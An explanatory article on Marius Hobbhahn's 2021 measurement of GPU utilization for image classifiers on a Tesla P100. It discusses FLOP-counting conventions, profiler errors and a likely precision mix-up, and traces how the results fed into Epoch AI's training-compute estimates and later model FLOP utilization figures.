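# Hobbhahn's measurement of neural network FLOP/s and GPU utilization, and its use in Epoch's compute estimates

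## What GPU utilization is, and why Epoch's researchers needed to measure it

In 2021 Marius Hobbhahn published *How to Measure FLOP/s for Neural Networks Empirically?*, a blog post about how much of a GPU's rated speed a neural network uses during training. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips most researchers use to train these networks. Hobbhahn tested 13 standard image classifiers on one model of GPU and found that most ran at 30% to 75% of its peak speed.

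The post was a side task in a larger project, "Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning", whose members went on to form Epoch (now Epoch AI), a research group that studies trends in AI. They were assembling a history of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the final version of each notable model. *Please Report Your Compute* (Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu, 2023) puts Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron at 7 × 10⁵ operations and GPT-4 at up to 3 × 10²⁵. Few papers state their training compute, so the group had to work out most of the totals from other facts. When a paper gave only the hardware and the training time, utilization was one of the missing facts.

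### Peak speed and the utilization rate

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of numbers stored in floating-point format, a computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP is a count of work, and FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is a speed. (Many authors write "FLOPs" or "FLOPS" for either, which causes a good deal of confusion.) Peak FLOP/s is the highest speed that a chip's datasheet gives for a stated number format. The utilization rate compares the two speeds:

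utilization rate = achieved FLOP/s ÷ peak FLOP/s

Hobbhahn's tests used a Tesla P100 GPU. NVIDIA's (2016) datasheet for the PCIe version gives a peak of 9.3 trillion FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers ("single precision") and 18.7 trillion with 16-bit numbers ("half precision"). At the single-precision peak, the chip would perform about 3.35 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in an hour. If a training run performs 1.34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in that hour, it averages 3.7 trillion FLOP/s, and its utilization rate is 40%. The same run's utilization would be 20% of the half-precision peak, so a utilization figure means little unless the reader knows which peak it refers to.

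A second factor of two comes from how operations are counted. GPUs have a hardware instruction, the fused multiply-add (FMA), that computes X × Y + Z in one step and, as NVIDIA explains in a white paper on floating-point arithmetic, rounds the result only once. Neural networks consist mostly of long sums of products, so nearly every multiplication is paired with an addition, and FMAs do almost all the arithmetic. NVIDIA's *Achieved FLOPs*, a page of its software documentation, defines the single-precision peak as the number of cores times the clock frequency times two, because an FMA does two operations at once. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Tesla P100 Accelerator* lists 3,584 cores, a clock speed of 1.48 billion cycles per second and a peak of 10.6 trillion FLOP/s for the faster, NVLink version of the chip, which matches the formula (3,584 × 1.48 billion × 2 = 10.6 trillion).

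Some software counts FLOP differently from NVIDIA. The library fvcore counts the operations in networks written in PyTorch, the framework Hobbhahn used, and it treats an FMA as one FLOP rather than two. Its documentation, in Detectron2's *Source code for fvcore.nn.flop_count*, warns that "Flop is not a well-defined concept." Utilization calculated from an fvcore count and an NVIDIA peak is half the true value. Published figures for models have the same problem. In *Questions about TorchVision MobileNet V2 GFLOPS in Pytorch website*, a forum user pointed out that PyTorch lists the small image classifier MobileNet V2 at 0.3 billion FLOP, while the network's own paper reports 300 million multiply-adds, which should be 0.6 billion FLOP. Using the wrong number format as well as the wrong FMA convention can make the result wrong by a factor of four, or the two errors can cancel out.

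Epoch AI's 2022 guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts an FMA as two FLOP because GPU specifications usually do. The arithmetic below uses the same convention.

### Why training costs three forward passes

Training repeats three steps. In the forward pass, the network computes an output from its input, and a loss function measures how wrong that output is. In the backward pass, the network computes gradients, which give the change in the loss for a small change in each weight. An update rule then adjusts the weights.

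The compute needed for the forward and backward passes is easy to work out for a single fully connected layer, in which every input feeds every output. A layer with N inputs and M outputs has N × M weights. If it processes B examples at a time, the batch is a B × N matrix X, the weights are an N × M matrix W, and the output is Y = XW. In the backward pass, the layer receives a matrix G of the same shape as Y, containing the gradient of the loss with respect to each output.

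| Step | Matrix product | Entries in the result | Multiply-adds per entry | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward: the output | XW | B × M | N | 2BNM |
| Backward: gradient for the weights | XᵀG | N × M | B | 2BNM |
| Backward: gradient for the inputs | GWᵀ | B × N | M | 2BNM |

The update rule uses the gradient for the weights, and the previous layer uses the gradient for the inputs as its own G. Computing each gradient takes as many FLOP as the forward pass, so the backward-forward ratio is 2:1 and a full training step takes 6BNM FLOP. With 1,024 inputs, 4,096 outputs and a batch of 512, the forward pass takes 4.3 billion FLOP and the backward pass takes 8.6 billion.

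The same derivation appears in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. Since N × M is the number of weights, the derivation leads to the standard rule that training a language model takes six FLOP per parameter for every token (roughly, a word fragment) of training data. Convolutional layers, which account for most of the computation in the classifiers Hobbhahn tested, apply one small set of weights at many positions in an image. They therefore do far more FLOP per weight, but they also reduce to matrix products, so the ratio still holds.

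The 2:1 ratio of backward to forward FLOP has exceptions, which Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla (2021) worked through in a companion post. The first layer of a network has no earlier layer to pass a gradient to, so its ratio is 1:1. The weight update also adds two FLOP per weight under plain gradient descent, once per batch. In the layer above, with a batch of 512, that is negligible compared with 3,072 FLOP. With a batch of one, the update takes as many FLOP as the forward pass, and the ratio rises to 3:1. Most modern networks are deep and use large batches, so their ratio stays close to 2:1.

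### Two formulas for training compute

The factor of three gives the operation-counting method, which needs the network's architecture and the amount of training data. An epoch here is one pass through the dataset:

training compute = FLOP per forward pass × 3 × number of examples × number of epochs

The GPU-time method ignores the architecture and starts from the hardware:

training compute = training time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization rate

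Both methods come from *AI and Compute*, which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published at OpenAI in 2018. The Epoch AI guide says it largely follows their work. Amodei and Hernandez counted operations when a paper gave enough detail. Otherwise, they used GPU time and typically assumed 33% utilization, a figure "based on our own experience". They wanted to be right within a factor of two or three, and they warned that the GPU-time method could easily be off by a factor of two.

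For some models they estimated compute both from GPU time and by counting operations. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, trained for five to six days on two GPUs, each with a peak of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s. At 33% utilization, that gives 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is one day's work at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Counting operations gives 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. The calculation is 1.2 million images times 90 epochs times 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image, times two because each multiply-add is two operations, and times three to cover the forward and backward passes.

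Researchers can also calculate a run's utilization instead of assuming it, by dividing the counted compute by what the chips could have done at full speed. The appendix to *AI and Compute* contains the numbers to do this for five models.

| Model | Counted compute (petaflop/s-days) | Same chips and days at peak speed | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0174 | 31% |
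| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.306 | 32% |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.28 | 30% |
| DeepSpeech2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.48 | 63% |
| Neural Architecture Search (12,800 small networks) | 22 | 94 | 23% |

Three of the five runs are very close to the assumed value, and the other two differ from each other by a factor of 2.7. Five runs are limited evidence, and any error in the reported training times directly affects the last column. Still, 33% looks like a reasonable average, though an unreliable estimate for any one model.

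Utilization matters little where operations can be counted, but many papers leave out the details needed to count them. Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu checked the papers that won awards or honorable mentions at three major AI conferences of 2021 (ICLR, AAAI and NeurIPS) and found that none stated its compute unambiguously. NeurIPS encouraged authors to report it, but typically required only the hardware and the training setup. Those details are enough for the first three factors in the GPU-time formula, but the reader has to guess the fourth, utilization. Any error in that guess changes the estimate proportionally, so a reader who assumes 30% for a run that achieved 60% will estimate half the training compute actually used.

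### Why chips fall short of their datasheets

Lennart Heim, whose series *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) Hobbhahn recommends, ranked the shortcomings of common hardware metrics by importance. The first was that datasheets list peak speeds for an ideal workload. Real training differs from that ideal in several ways.

Memory is usually the first obstacle. A chip can only do arithmetic on numbers that have arrived from memory, and NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* shows how to check whether they arrive fast enough. The V100, successor to the P100, has a half-precision peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and reads about 900 billion bytes per second from its main memory. To keep its arithmetic units busy, a program must therefore do about 139 FLOP for each byte it moves. The fully connected layer from the derivation above, with its batch of 512, does 315, so arithmetic limits its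 speed. With a single example, the same layer must still read all four million weights but uses each only once. It then does about 1 FLOP per byte, and memory limits it to 0.9 trillion FLOP/s, less than 1% of the peak. Simple operations do even less arithmetic per byte. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, does a quarter of a FLOP per byte at any batch size. Such operations add almost nothing to the FLOP count, but they take time, which lowers utilization.

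When a model is trained on several GPUs, the chips have to exchange data over links that are slower than their own memory, and they may sit idle while they wait. Epoch AI therefore expects higher utilization for small models that fit on one chip than for large ones spread over many. Hobbhahn's tests used a single GPU, so they could not measure this loss.

Utilization also falls when work doesn't divide evenly among a GPU's processors. A GPU runs a network as a series of programs called kernels, and one layer may launch several. The GPU splits each kernel into blocks and assigns them to its processors. In NVIDIA's example, a chip with 8 processors runs a kernel of 12 blocks. The first 8 blocks fill the chip, but the remaining 4 leave half of it idle, so the kernel uses only 75% of the available capacity even if every block runs perfectly. Very small kernels can leave nearly the whole chip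 idle.

How much each of these lowers utilization depends on the layer sizes, the batch size, the chip and the software, so someone has to measure utilization by timing a real training run and counting its FLOP, rather than look it up on a datasheet. The obvious tool is a profiler, which records what a program does while it runs, such as which kernels run and for how long. NVIDIA's *Kernel Profiling Guide* describes one that inserts its own libraries into the running program and can collect measurements from the GPU whenever a kernel launches. PyTorch's built-in profiler instead calculates FLOP from formulas, which it has only for matrix multiplication and two-dimensional convolution.

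## How the measurement was made, what it found and how reliable it is

Hobbhahn ran the experiments in Google Colab, a service that runs Python notebooks on Google's machines and seemed to offer the P100 by default. The 13 networks were five ResNets (ResNet-18, 34, 50, 101 and 152), four VGGs (VGG-11, 13, 16 and 19), AlexNet, Wide ResNet-50-2, MobileNet V2 and EfficientNet-B0. Each sorted color images of 224 × 224 pixels into 10 classes. Some runs used random numbers in batches of several sizes, and others used the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset. Random inputs are good enough because only the speed of training matters, not what the network learns.

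Hobbhahn calculated utilization in four ways:

| Calculation | Source of the FLOP count | Work covered |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | fvcore's count for the forward pass, times three | Training |
| One | PyProf's count for both passes | A single image |
| Batch | PyProf's count for both passes | One batch |
| Epoch | PyProf's count for both passes | One pass through the dataset |

PyProf is an NVIDIA profiling tool, which the post calls "profiler_nvtx". All four calculations divide the FLOP count by the time on the GPU and the chip's peak speed, so the theory figure is:

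utilization rate = 3 × forward FLOP ÷ (GPU time × peak FLOP/s)

The factor of three assumes a backward-forward ratio of 2:1. Hobbhahn wanted to check that assumption with a tool that also counts the backward pass, and most of the problems arose in that check.

### How PyProf counts FLOP

The forward pass was easy to measure. The packages fvcore, ptflops and pthflops and PyTorch's profiler gave nearly the same counts once Hobbhahn had adjusted for how they count a fused multiply-add (FMA). The three packages count an FMA as one FLOP, while the profilers count it as two, so Hobbhahn halved the profilers' figures. Sovrasov (2018), in *ptflops*, labels the result "macs", for multiply-accumulates. None of the four tools counted the backward pass.

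Agrawal and Kolodziej's *PyProf* (2019) gives FLOP for "almost every GPU kernel" in both the forward and backward passes. By the time of the experiment, though, NVIDIA had announced on the *PyProf* page that it would stop contributing on June 30, 2021, and had pointed users to a newer profiler, DLProf. Hobbhahn couldn't install DLProf in Colab, and on another computer it gave him no FLOP figures.

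While a program runs, PyProf intercepts calls to PyTorch's functions and records each operation's name and the shapes and number formats of its inputs. A separate NVIDIA program, Nsight Systems, records which kernels ran and for how long. PyProf then matches kernels to operations and, as NVIDIA's *Automating End-to-End PyTorch Profiling* (2020) shows, calculates each kernel's FLOP rather than counting the operations that the GPU executes. In its source code comments, NVIDIA calls the matching "a heuristic and not a foolproof method".

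PyProf can overcount the FLOPs in fully connected layers. In the forward pass, it checks each kernel's name for certain strings, such as "gemm" (general matrix multiplication) and "splitKreduce_kernel", and gives any kernel that matches the FLOP count of the whole layer. This is correct when a single kernel computes the whole matrix product. But a GPU sometimes splits the long sums in the product into parts, then launches a splitKreduce kernel to add the parts together. Both kernels' names match, so PyProf would count the layer twice.

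For a layer with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and a batch of 64, the forward count would be 4.3 billion FLOP instead of 2.1 billion. The backward code counts the first two matrix kernels in full and any extra ones as zero, a safeguard the forward code lacks. The backward count would therefore stay at the correct 4.3 billion, and the layer's backward-to-forward ratio would look like 1:1.

PyProf can also undercount. It assigns zero FLOP to any operation it doesn't support. Every kernel's record also starts at zero, so a kernel that PyProf fails to match to an operation would probably keep a count of zero.

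Hobbhahn found that PyProf gave some operations in AlexNet zero FLOP and counted others more than once. In VGG-13's forward pass, it counted a single operation 16 times, which is what would happen if one layer launched 16 kernels with names on the list. In some networks, the count per image also changed with the batch size, although a batch of 64 should take exactly 64 times the FLOP of a single image. This is possibly because NVIDIA's libraries choose different kernels for different batch sizes. The post doesn't trace the errors to their causes, so these explanations are inferences from the source code, but they fit everything Hobbhahn reported.

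Hobbhahn went through the profiler's output and deleted the duplicate entries, which made the counts per image slightly more consistent. The missing operations were still not counted, although the GPU spent time on them, so the one, batch and epoch figures are too low.

After the clean-up, the ratio of backward to forward FLOP was 2:1 for convolutional and fully connected layers and 1:1 for ReLU, dropout and pooling. Hobbhahn concluded that 2:1 was very likely right for whole networks. It is right, but PyProf is weak evidence for it, and the matrix derivation is a much better reason to believe it. For a fully connected layer, PyProf's formulas assign the same FLOP to the forward kernel and to each of two backward kernels, so they give 2:1 whenever the matching works. Its formulas for ReLU and dropout ignore the direction, so they give 1:1.

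Counting both passes has since become easier with PyTorch's *FlopCounterMode*, which intercepts operations in the backward pass as well as the forward pass. It still relies on formulas, and it counts most operations without one as zero. Hobbhahn had not tested profilers again when a reader on the forum LessWrong asked whether they had become more precise.

### The utilization rates

Most networks had a GPU utilization between 0.3 and 0.75. The theory figures were often close to the batch and epoch figures, which usually agreed with each other. Training on one image at a time was much less efficient, as Hobbhahn had expected.

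Batch size had little effect on training time. Hobbhahn tested five networks at different batch sizes, and four trained slightly faster with larger batches. VGG-13 was an unexplained exception. Hobbhahn had expected a bigger difference, and suggested that some of the overhead that larger batches reduce might not show up in GPU time.

The agreement between theory and PyProf supports the FLOP counts, at least for the networks where PyProf missed little. It isn't evidence that the peak speed is right, because all four calculations divide by the same peak speed, and an error in it would shift every figure by the same factor.

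MobileNet V2 and EfficientNet-B0 were far below the rest, at around 0.04.

### Why MobileNet and EfficientNet scored so low

Hobbhahn called these two results implausible and attributed them to the profiler miscounting the FLOP in "inverted bottleneck" layers, which both networks use. That can't be the whole explanation, because the theory calculation was also low and takes its FLOP from fvcore, not PyProf.

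A better explanation is that these networks really do use the GPU inefficiently. An inverted bottleneck starts with a 1 × 1 convolution that increases the number of channels, the values stored for each position in the image. A depthwise convolution then filters each channel separately, and another 1 × 1 convolution reduces the number of channels. Designers of small networks like filtering channels separately because it greatly reduces arithmetic, but it reduces memory traffic much less.

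In a 3 × 3 depthwise convolution, each output value takes nine multiply-adds, or 18 FLOP. With 32-bit numbers, the GPU has to read at least one 4-byte input and write one 4-byte output for each value, so it does at most 18 ÷ 8 = 2.25 FLOP per byte. An ordinary 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels does 1,152 FLOP for the same 8 bytes. NVIDIA's datasheet gives the 16 GB P100 a memory bandwidth of 732 billion bytes per second, so the depthwise convolution can run at no more than 1.65 trillion FLOP/s, or 18% of the single-precision peak. On the 12 GB version, which has less bandwidth, the limit is 13%. Half precision doesn't raise these percentages, because it halves the bytes but also doubles the peak.

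Depthwise convolutions do only a small part of the arithmetic in these networks, so the calculation should cover a whole block. One of MobileNet V2's early blocks expands 24 channels to 144 and then reduces them to 24 again. Its forward pass takes 16,416 FLOP per image position. The block also contains activation functions and batch normalization, which rescales the values and has to read them twice during training. If every operation reads its input from memory and writes its output back, the block moves 8,832 bytes per position. That is 1.9 FLOP per byte, which limits the block to 15% of peak. A later block that expands 64 channels to 384 is limited to 35%.

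These limits are still well above 0.04, so memory bandwidth doesn't explain the whole shortfall. Real kernels rarely reach the memory limit, and slow depthwise kernels could explain the rest. A very low rate is still plausible for this kind of network, and there's no good reason to reject the two results as measurement errors. 30% utilization is a poor assumption when estimating a MobileNet's training compute from GPU time.

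### Half or single precision?

The more serious problem concerns the peak speed. Hobbhahn divided FLOP counts that treat an FMA as one operation by a peak that treats it as two. This alone halves the calculated utilization rate. Hobbhahn noticed the mismatch but decided that it cancels out, because PyTorch "automatically transforms all single-precision tensors to half-precision during training". On this reasoning, correcting the FMA count would double the numerator, but switching to the half-precision peak would also double the denominator.

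PyTorch doesn't do this by default. According to PyTorch's *Automatic Mixed Precision package*, operations switch to lower precision only where the programmer has turned on a feature called autocast, and some stay in single precision even there. Its examples assume 32-bit numbers everywhere else. NVIDIA's sample script for profiling image classifiers with PyProf also uses explicit commands to convert the network and the images to half precision.

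The post mentions neither autocast nor an explicit conversion. The Colab notebook that it links to would settle the matter. If the notebook uses neither of them, the networks trained in single precision, and the mismatch doesn't cancel. All the utilization rates would then double. The main range would become 0.6 to 1.5, and MobileNet and EfficientNet would rise to about 0.08. (The post also doesn't say which version of the P100 it used, but NVIDIA's single-precision peaks for the two versions differ by only 14%.)

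A utilization rate of 1.5 is possible because counters such as fvcore can overcount the FLOP in a convolution. They assume that the GPU computes it directly, multiplying every weight by every input it applies to. Faster algorithms such as Winograd convolution need fewer FLOP, as a commenter points out in *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter (with __torch_dispatch__)*.

A small case shows the trick. Suppose a filter with weights g₀, g₁ and g₂ slides along four inputs d₀ to d₃ and produces two outputs:

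y₀ = d₀g₀ + d₁g₁ + d₂g₂

y₁ = d₁g₀ + d₂g₁ + d₃g₂

Computing these directly takes six multiplications. Winograd's method takes four:

m₁ = (d₀ − d₂)g₀

m₂ = (d₁ + d₂)(g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/2

m₃ = (d₂ − d₁)(g₀ − g₁ + g₂)/2

m₄ = (d₁ − d₃)g₂

The outputs are then y₀ = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ and y₁ = m₂ − m₃ − m₄. The sums of weights need computing only once per filter. In two dimensions, the same method produces a 2 × 2 block of outputs from a 3 × 3 filter with 16 multiplications instead of 36, a 2.25-fold reduction. The method needs extra additions, but they are a small part of the work in a layer with many channels.

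A GPU that uses the Winograd method can finish a convolution faster than its peak speed would allow for the direct calculation. VGG networks are ideal for this method because all their convolutions are 3 × 3. NVIDIA's library of neural network routines, cuDNN, includes a Winograd convolution. In *Optimizing Batched Winograd Convolution on GPUs*, Yan, Wang and Chu (2020) used it as the baseline for their own single-precision version.

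Older benchmarks of the same chip can show whether such rates occur in practice. W3Cschool reproduces results that TensorFlow's developers published in 2017. TensorFlow is Google's rival to PyTorch. According to NCSA, a supercomputing center at the University of Illinois, those tests ran on P100s in an NVIDIA DGX-1, a server that uses the faster NVLink version of the chip. The table below estimates FLOP/s by multiplying the reported speed on one GPU by the usual multiply-add count for each network, then by two for the FLOP in each multiply-add and by three for the work of the forward and backward passes.

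| Network | Images per second | Multiply-adds per image, forward (billions) | Share of single-precision peak | Share of half-precision peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 219 | 3.9 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-152 | 91.8 | 11.3 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| VGG-16 | 154 | 15.5 | 1.35 | 0.68 |

The benchmark table doesn't state the number format, but it was probably single precision. The hardware vendor Exxact's *NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 Benchmarks* shows that a later version of the test script uses 32-bit numbers unless the user asks for 16-bit ones. If the benchmark did use single precision, VGG-16 trained at 135% of the P100's nominal peak.

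The last column can be compared with Hobbhahn's figures, because counting an FMA as one FLOP and dividing by the single-precision peak gives the same result as counting it as two and dividing by the half-precision peak. The values run from 0.24 to 0.68, close to Hobbhahn's 0.3 to 0.75, so his method would give roughly the post's numbers for ordinary single-precision training. This isn't proof, because the software was different and four years older. But most likely the networks trained in single precision and the post reports their speed as a share of the half-precision peak. Most of them would then have reached at least 60% of the single-precision peak.

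Hobbhahn had warned readers about this sort of thing, writing "It is very possible that I made rookie mistakes" and asking for help.

### One chip, one kind of network

Even with the precision question settled, the results would be hard to apply to other hardware. To stay busy, the P100 needs to perform about 13 FLOP for each byte it reads from memory at its single-precision peak and about 26 at its half-precision peak, compared with 139 for the V100. A network that keeps a P100 busy can easily leave a V100 idle while data loads from memory. Researchers at the University of Toronto saw a similar pattern with two other NVIDIA GPUs. Networks trained faster on the more advanced Titan Xp than on the P4000, but still left much of the Titan Xp's computing capacity unused.

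Hobbhahn tested no language models either. Their layers are mostly large matrix products, without the 3 × 3 convolutions that let Winograd's method push rates above 1. The largest language models also train on thousands of chips that have to exchange data.

Measured utilization also depends on whether idle time is counted. Hobbhahn measured GPU time, which excludes periods when the GPU waits for the rest of the computer to load images or prepare the next kernel. If a GPU runs at 40% of its peak while working but is idle for a quarter of the time, its utilization over the whole run is 30%. The GPU-time method requires the lower figure because papers usually report how long training took from start to finish.

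## How the results entered Epoch's training-compute estimates

Hobbhahn's work contributed to two numbers that Epoch uses: the factor of three that converts the compute for a forward pass into the compute for a full training step, and a default utilization rate for the GPU-time method. The factor of three has proved reliable. The utilization rate was always a rough guess, and many recent training runs fall below it.

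### The backward-forward ratio

In their companion post, Hobbhahn and Sevilla put the backward-forward ratio between 1:1 and 3:1. For a network of fully connected layers trained with plain gradient descent, their formula simplifies to:

backward-forward ratio = 2 − f + 1/B

Here f is the first layer's share of the forward FLOP, B is the batch size, and 1/B accounts for the weight update. The ratio approaches 3:1 when f is near 0 and B is 1, and 1:1 when f is near 1 and B is large.

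Hobbhahn and Sevilla built small networks to show these extremes. LinearNet connects every value in a 224 × 224 color image to 4,096 outputs, so nearly all its weights are in the first layer. OneNet has a single input, so almost none are. The layer sizes in their code give these ratios:

| Network | First layer's share of forward FLOP | Ratio, batch of 1 | Ratio, batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearNet | 99.9% | 2.00 | 1.02 |
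| OneNet | 0.8% | 2.99 | 2.01 |
| Small convolutional network | 43% | 1.57 | 1.57 |

The convolutional network uses each weight at hundreds or thousands of positions in the image, so the weight update is negligible even for one image, and batch size makes no visible difference. The network's ratio is below 2:1 only because it has just two convolutional layers. With 100 more layers between them, the ratio would be 1.98.

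PyProf's counts showed the same pattern, but they are weak confirmation because Hobbhahn and Sevilla had again corrected them by hand.

The choice of optimizer matters little in practice. By their count, the popular optimizer Adam takes about 18 FLOP per weight instead of two, which changes the 1/B term to 9/B. The ratio could reach 11:1 with a batch of one, but with a batch of 512 the update adds less than 0.02 to it.

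In its 2022 guide, Epoch AI uses a 2:1 ratio of backward to forward FLOP, so it multiplies the forward pass by 3. Two appendices still use 3.5. One of them assumes five FLOP per parameter in the backward pass and two in the forward pass, which is probably left over from an earlier draft. The 17% difference is much smaller than the uncertainty about utilization.

### Why Epoch chose 30% and 40%

Epoch AI suggested a utilization rate of 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks when using the GPU-time method. Both are near the bottom of the 30% to 75% range that Hobbhahn had measured on a single P100.

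The other evidence in the guide came mostly from training on many chips. The highest figures were from teams that had worked hard on efficiency. Researchers from NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft reached 43% to 52% utilization with Megatron-LM, their software for training large language models, and Google reported 56.5% for its language model LaMDA. Utilization was lower for GPT-3, at 25%, and for Google's translation model GShard, at 39%. OpenAI had assumed 33%. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines assumed 25% for large projects that try to optimize and 10% for those that don't try hard.

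Epoch AI didn't calculate its two defaults from these figures, but there were good reasons to set them low. Large models need many GPUs, which lose time exchanging data, and most researchers don't tune their code as carefully as the Megatron-LM team. When Epoch AI asked a few PhD students, the typical answer was "I press the train button and wait".

Epoch AI's guide also repeats Hobbhahn's mistake about number formats. It wrongly states that PyTorch has automatically used half precision on supported hardware since mid-2020. The mistake does little harm for the P100, because Hobbhahn's utilization rates are probably shares of the half-precision peak, so multiplying them by that peak gives the right speed. It could do a lot of harm for newer chips, where half precision is far more than twice as fast as single precision. Each processor on an H100, which NVIDIA released in 2022, can do 16 times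 as many half-precision FLOP per clock cycle as ordinary single-precision FLOP.

### Image GPT and the case for counting operations

The guide's worked example is Image GPT, an OpenAI model that generates images. OpenAI said that the large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days but didn't give the number format. Epoch AI assumed half precision, because a large company had trained the model recently, and used the V100's peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s. The chip reaches that speed only on its tensor cores, which are circuits built for matrix products, and only if the layers have suitable sizes. Epoch AI therefore chose 30% rather than 40%:

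2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.30 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

At 75%, the top of Hobbhahn's range, the same run would come to 2.0 × 10²² FLOP, 2.5 times as much.

Epoch AI judged the profilers it tried unfit for measuring full training runs. Even a perfect profiler would not have helped, because it has to run during training and Epoch AI needed estimates for models that other people had already trained.

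Epoch AI recommends counting operations when a paper gives enough detail, and ideally also estimating from GPU time as a check. For the few models where Epoch could do both, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. If the GPU-time estimates assumed 30% utilization and were otherwise correct, true utilization was between 18% and 51%. This agreement is encouraging, but papers detailed enough for both methods may not be typical.

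Counting operations can also produce large errors. In another of the guide's examples, a convolutional layer applies 16 filters of 5 × 5 × 5 weights and produces 200 × 200 × 16 outputs. Each output takes 125 multiply-adds, so the layer takes 160 million FLOP per image. Epoch AI gets 1.024 trillion, 6,400 times too many, because its formula uses the image's height and width instead of the filter's. Its total for the whole network is about 700 times too high. A table elsewhere in the guide has the correct formula, but the wrong one is still in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the current documentation for its database of notable models.

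### Epoch's current defaults

Epoch AI now gives 30% to 50% as the typical utilization rate for large distributed training runs. When a developer doesn't report a rate, Epoch AI bases its estimate on comparable models from the same period. It still prefers counting operations, and its worked example is still Image GPT, with a utilization rate of 30%.

Each entry in the database also has a confidence grade, which stands for a 90% interval:

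| Grade | Range around the estimate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | Only the utilization rate is unknown |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | MedBERT, trained for a week on one V100 in an unknown number format |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | GPT-4, whose training time and hardware come from secondhand reports |

If the true utilization rate is between 30% and 50%, a guess in that range is off by at most a factor of 1.7, well within the range for the "Confident" grade. For MedBERT, Epoch AI says the missing number format could change the estimate by up to a factor of four.

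### Model FLOP utilization

Developers of language models now usually report model FLOP utilization (MFU), which Google introduced in its 2022 paper on the language model PaLM. It counts only the FLOP that the model mathematically requires. In the definition that NVIDIA (2026) gives:

MFU = tokens per second × required FLOP per token ÷ (number of GPUs × peak FLOP/s per GPU)

Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) instead counts all the FLOP the chips execute. HFU and MFU differ when training software recomputes activations, the intermediate outputs of each layer. The backward pass needs these values, but storing them takes a lot of memory, so the software often discards them and calculates them again. If it recomputes all of them, a training step takes as many FLOP as four forward passes instead of three. HFU is then a third higher than MFU, but the model doesn't train any faster.

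NVIDIA's engineers saw this happen with a video-generation model trained on 256 GPUs (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026, *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*). The training software reported an MFU of 26%, while counters on the chips showed 34%. Full recomputation explains the gap, since 26% × 4/3 is about 35%.

MFU is the better rate for the GPU-time method because it covers the same work as the operation-counting method. But according to NVIDIA, most reports before PaLM used HFU, so some of the utilization rates cited in Epoch's guide may be too high for this purpose. If the Megatron-LM runs recomputed all their activations, their utilization of 43% to 52% would correspond to an MFU of 32% to 39%, much closer to the guide's 30%.

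### What recent training runs achieved

Some well-known runs are within Epoch's range. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached an MFU of 38% to 43% on H100s, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026).

Many others are below it. Pedersen and colleagues examined 608 training jobs that an NVIDIA research group ran in August and September 2025, and found an average MFU of 25%. The largest jobs, on 5,888 GPUs each, averaged less than 14%. In a later survey of its GPUs, NVIDIA found an average utilization of 17.2% for language model training and 30% to 40% for the best-tuned runs. The survey's figures come from counters on the chips, which include recomputed work, so the average MFU for language model training was probably no higher than 17.2%.

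xAI had an MFU of about 11% across its GPUs, according to an internal memo described in The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*. A researcher at a rival company called that appallingly low, but said most of xAI's competitors struggled to get above 40%.

Averages like these may include many small experiments that nobody tried to optimize. A better test of Epoch's default is a large, finished model whose developer published enough to estimate compute both ways. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, provides enough detail to do this. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters per token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, pretraining (the main phase of training) took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

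Pretraining ran for 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs, each with a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s. At 30% utilization, the GPU-time method gives 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 2.3 times the counted figure. This gap is within the factor of three for a "Confident" estimate, but larger than any in Epoch's 2022 check. The counted compute implies only 13% utilization over the whole period.

Reflection's figures explain most of the shortfall. Beam's MFU was 21% at a steady pace but averaged 18%, because the system took time to return to full speed after each restart. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into steps that Reflection kept in the final training run. The rest went to failures, restarts, lost progress and other uses of the cluster. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives 14%, close to the implied rate. So even a developer's own MFU can be too high for the GPU-time method if the reported training time includes interruptions.

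### Number formats, experts and reinforcement learning

Utilization figures for newer models are also harder to compare because many of these models train partly in 8-bit or 4-bit formats, which have higher peak speeds. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines MFU using the peak for the format in use. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses the 16-bit peak even for 4-bit training, so its MFU can exceed 100%.

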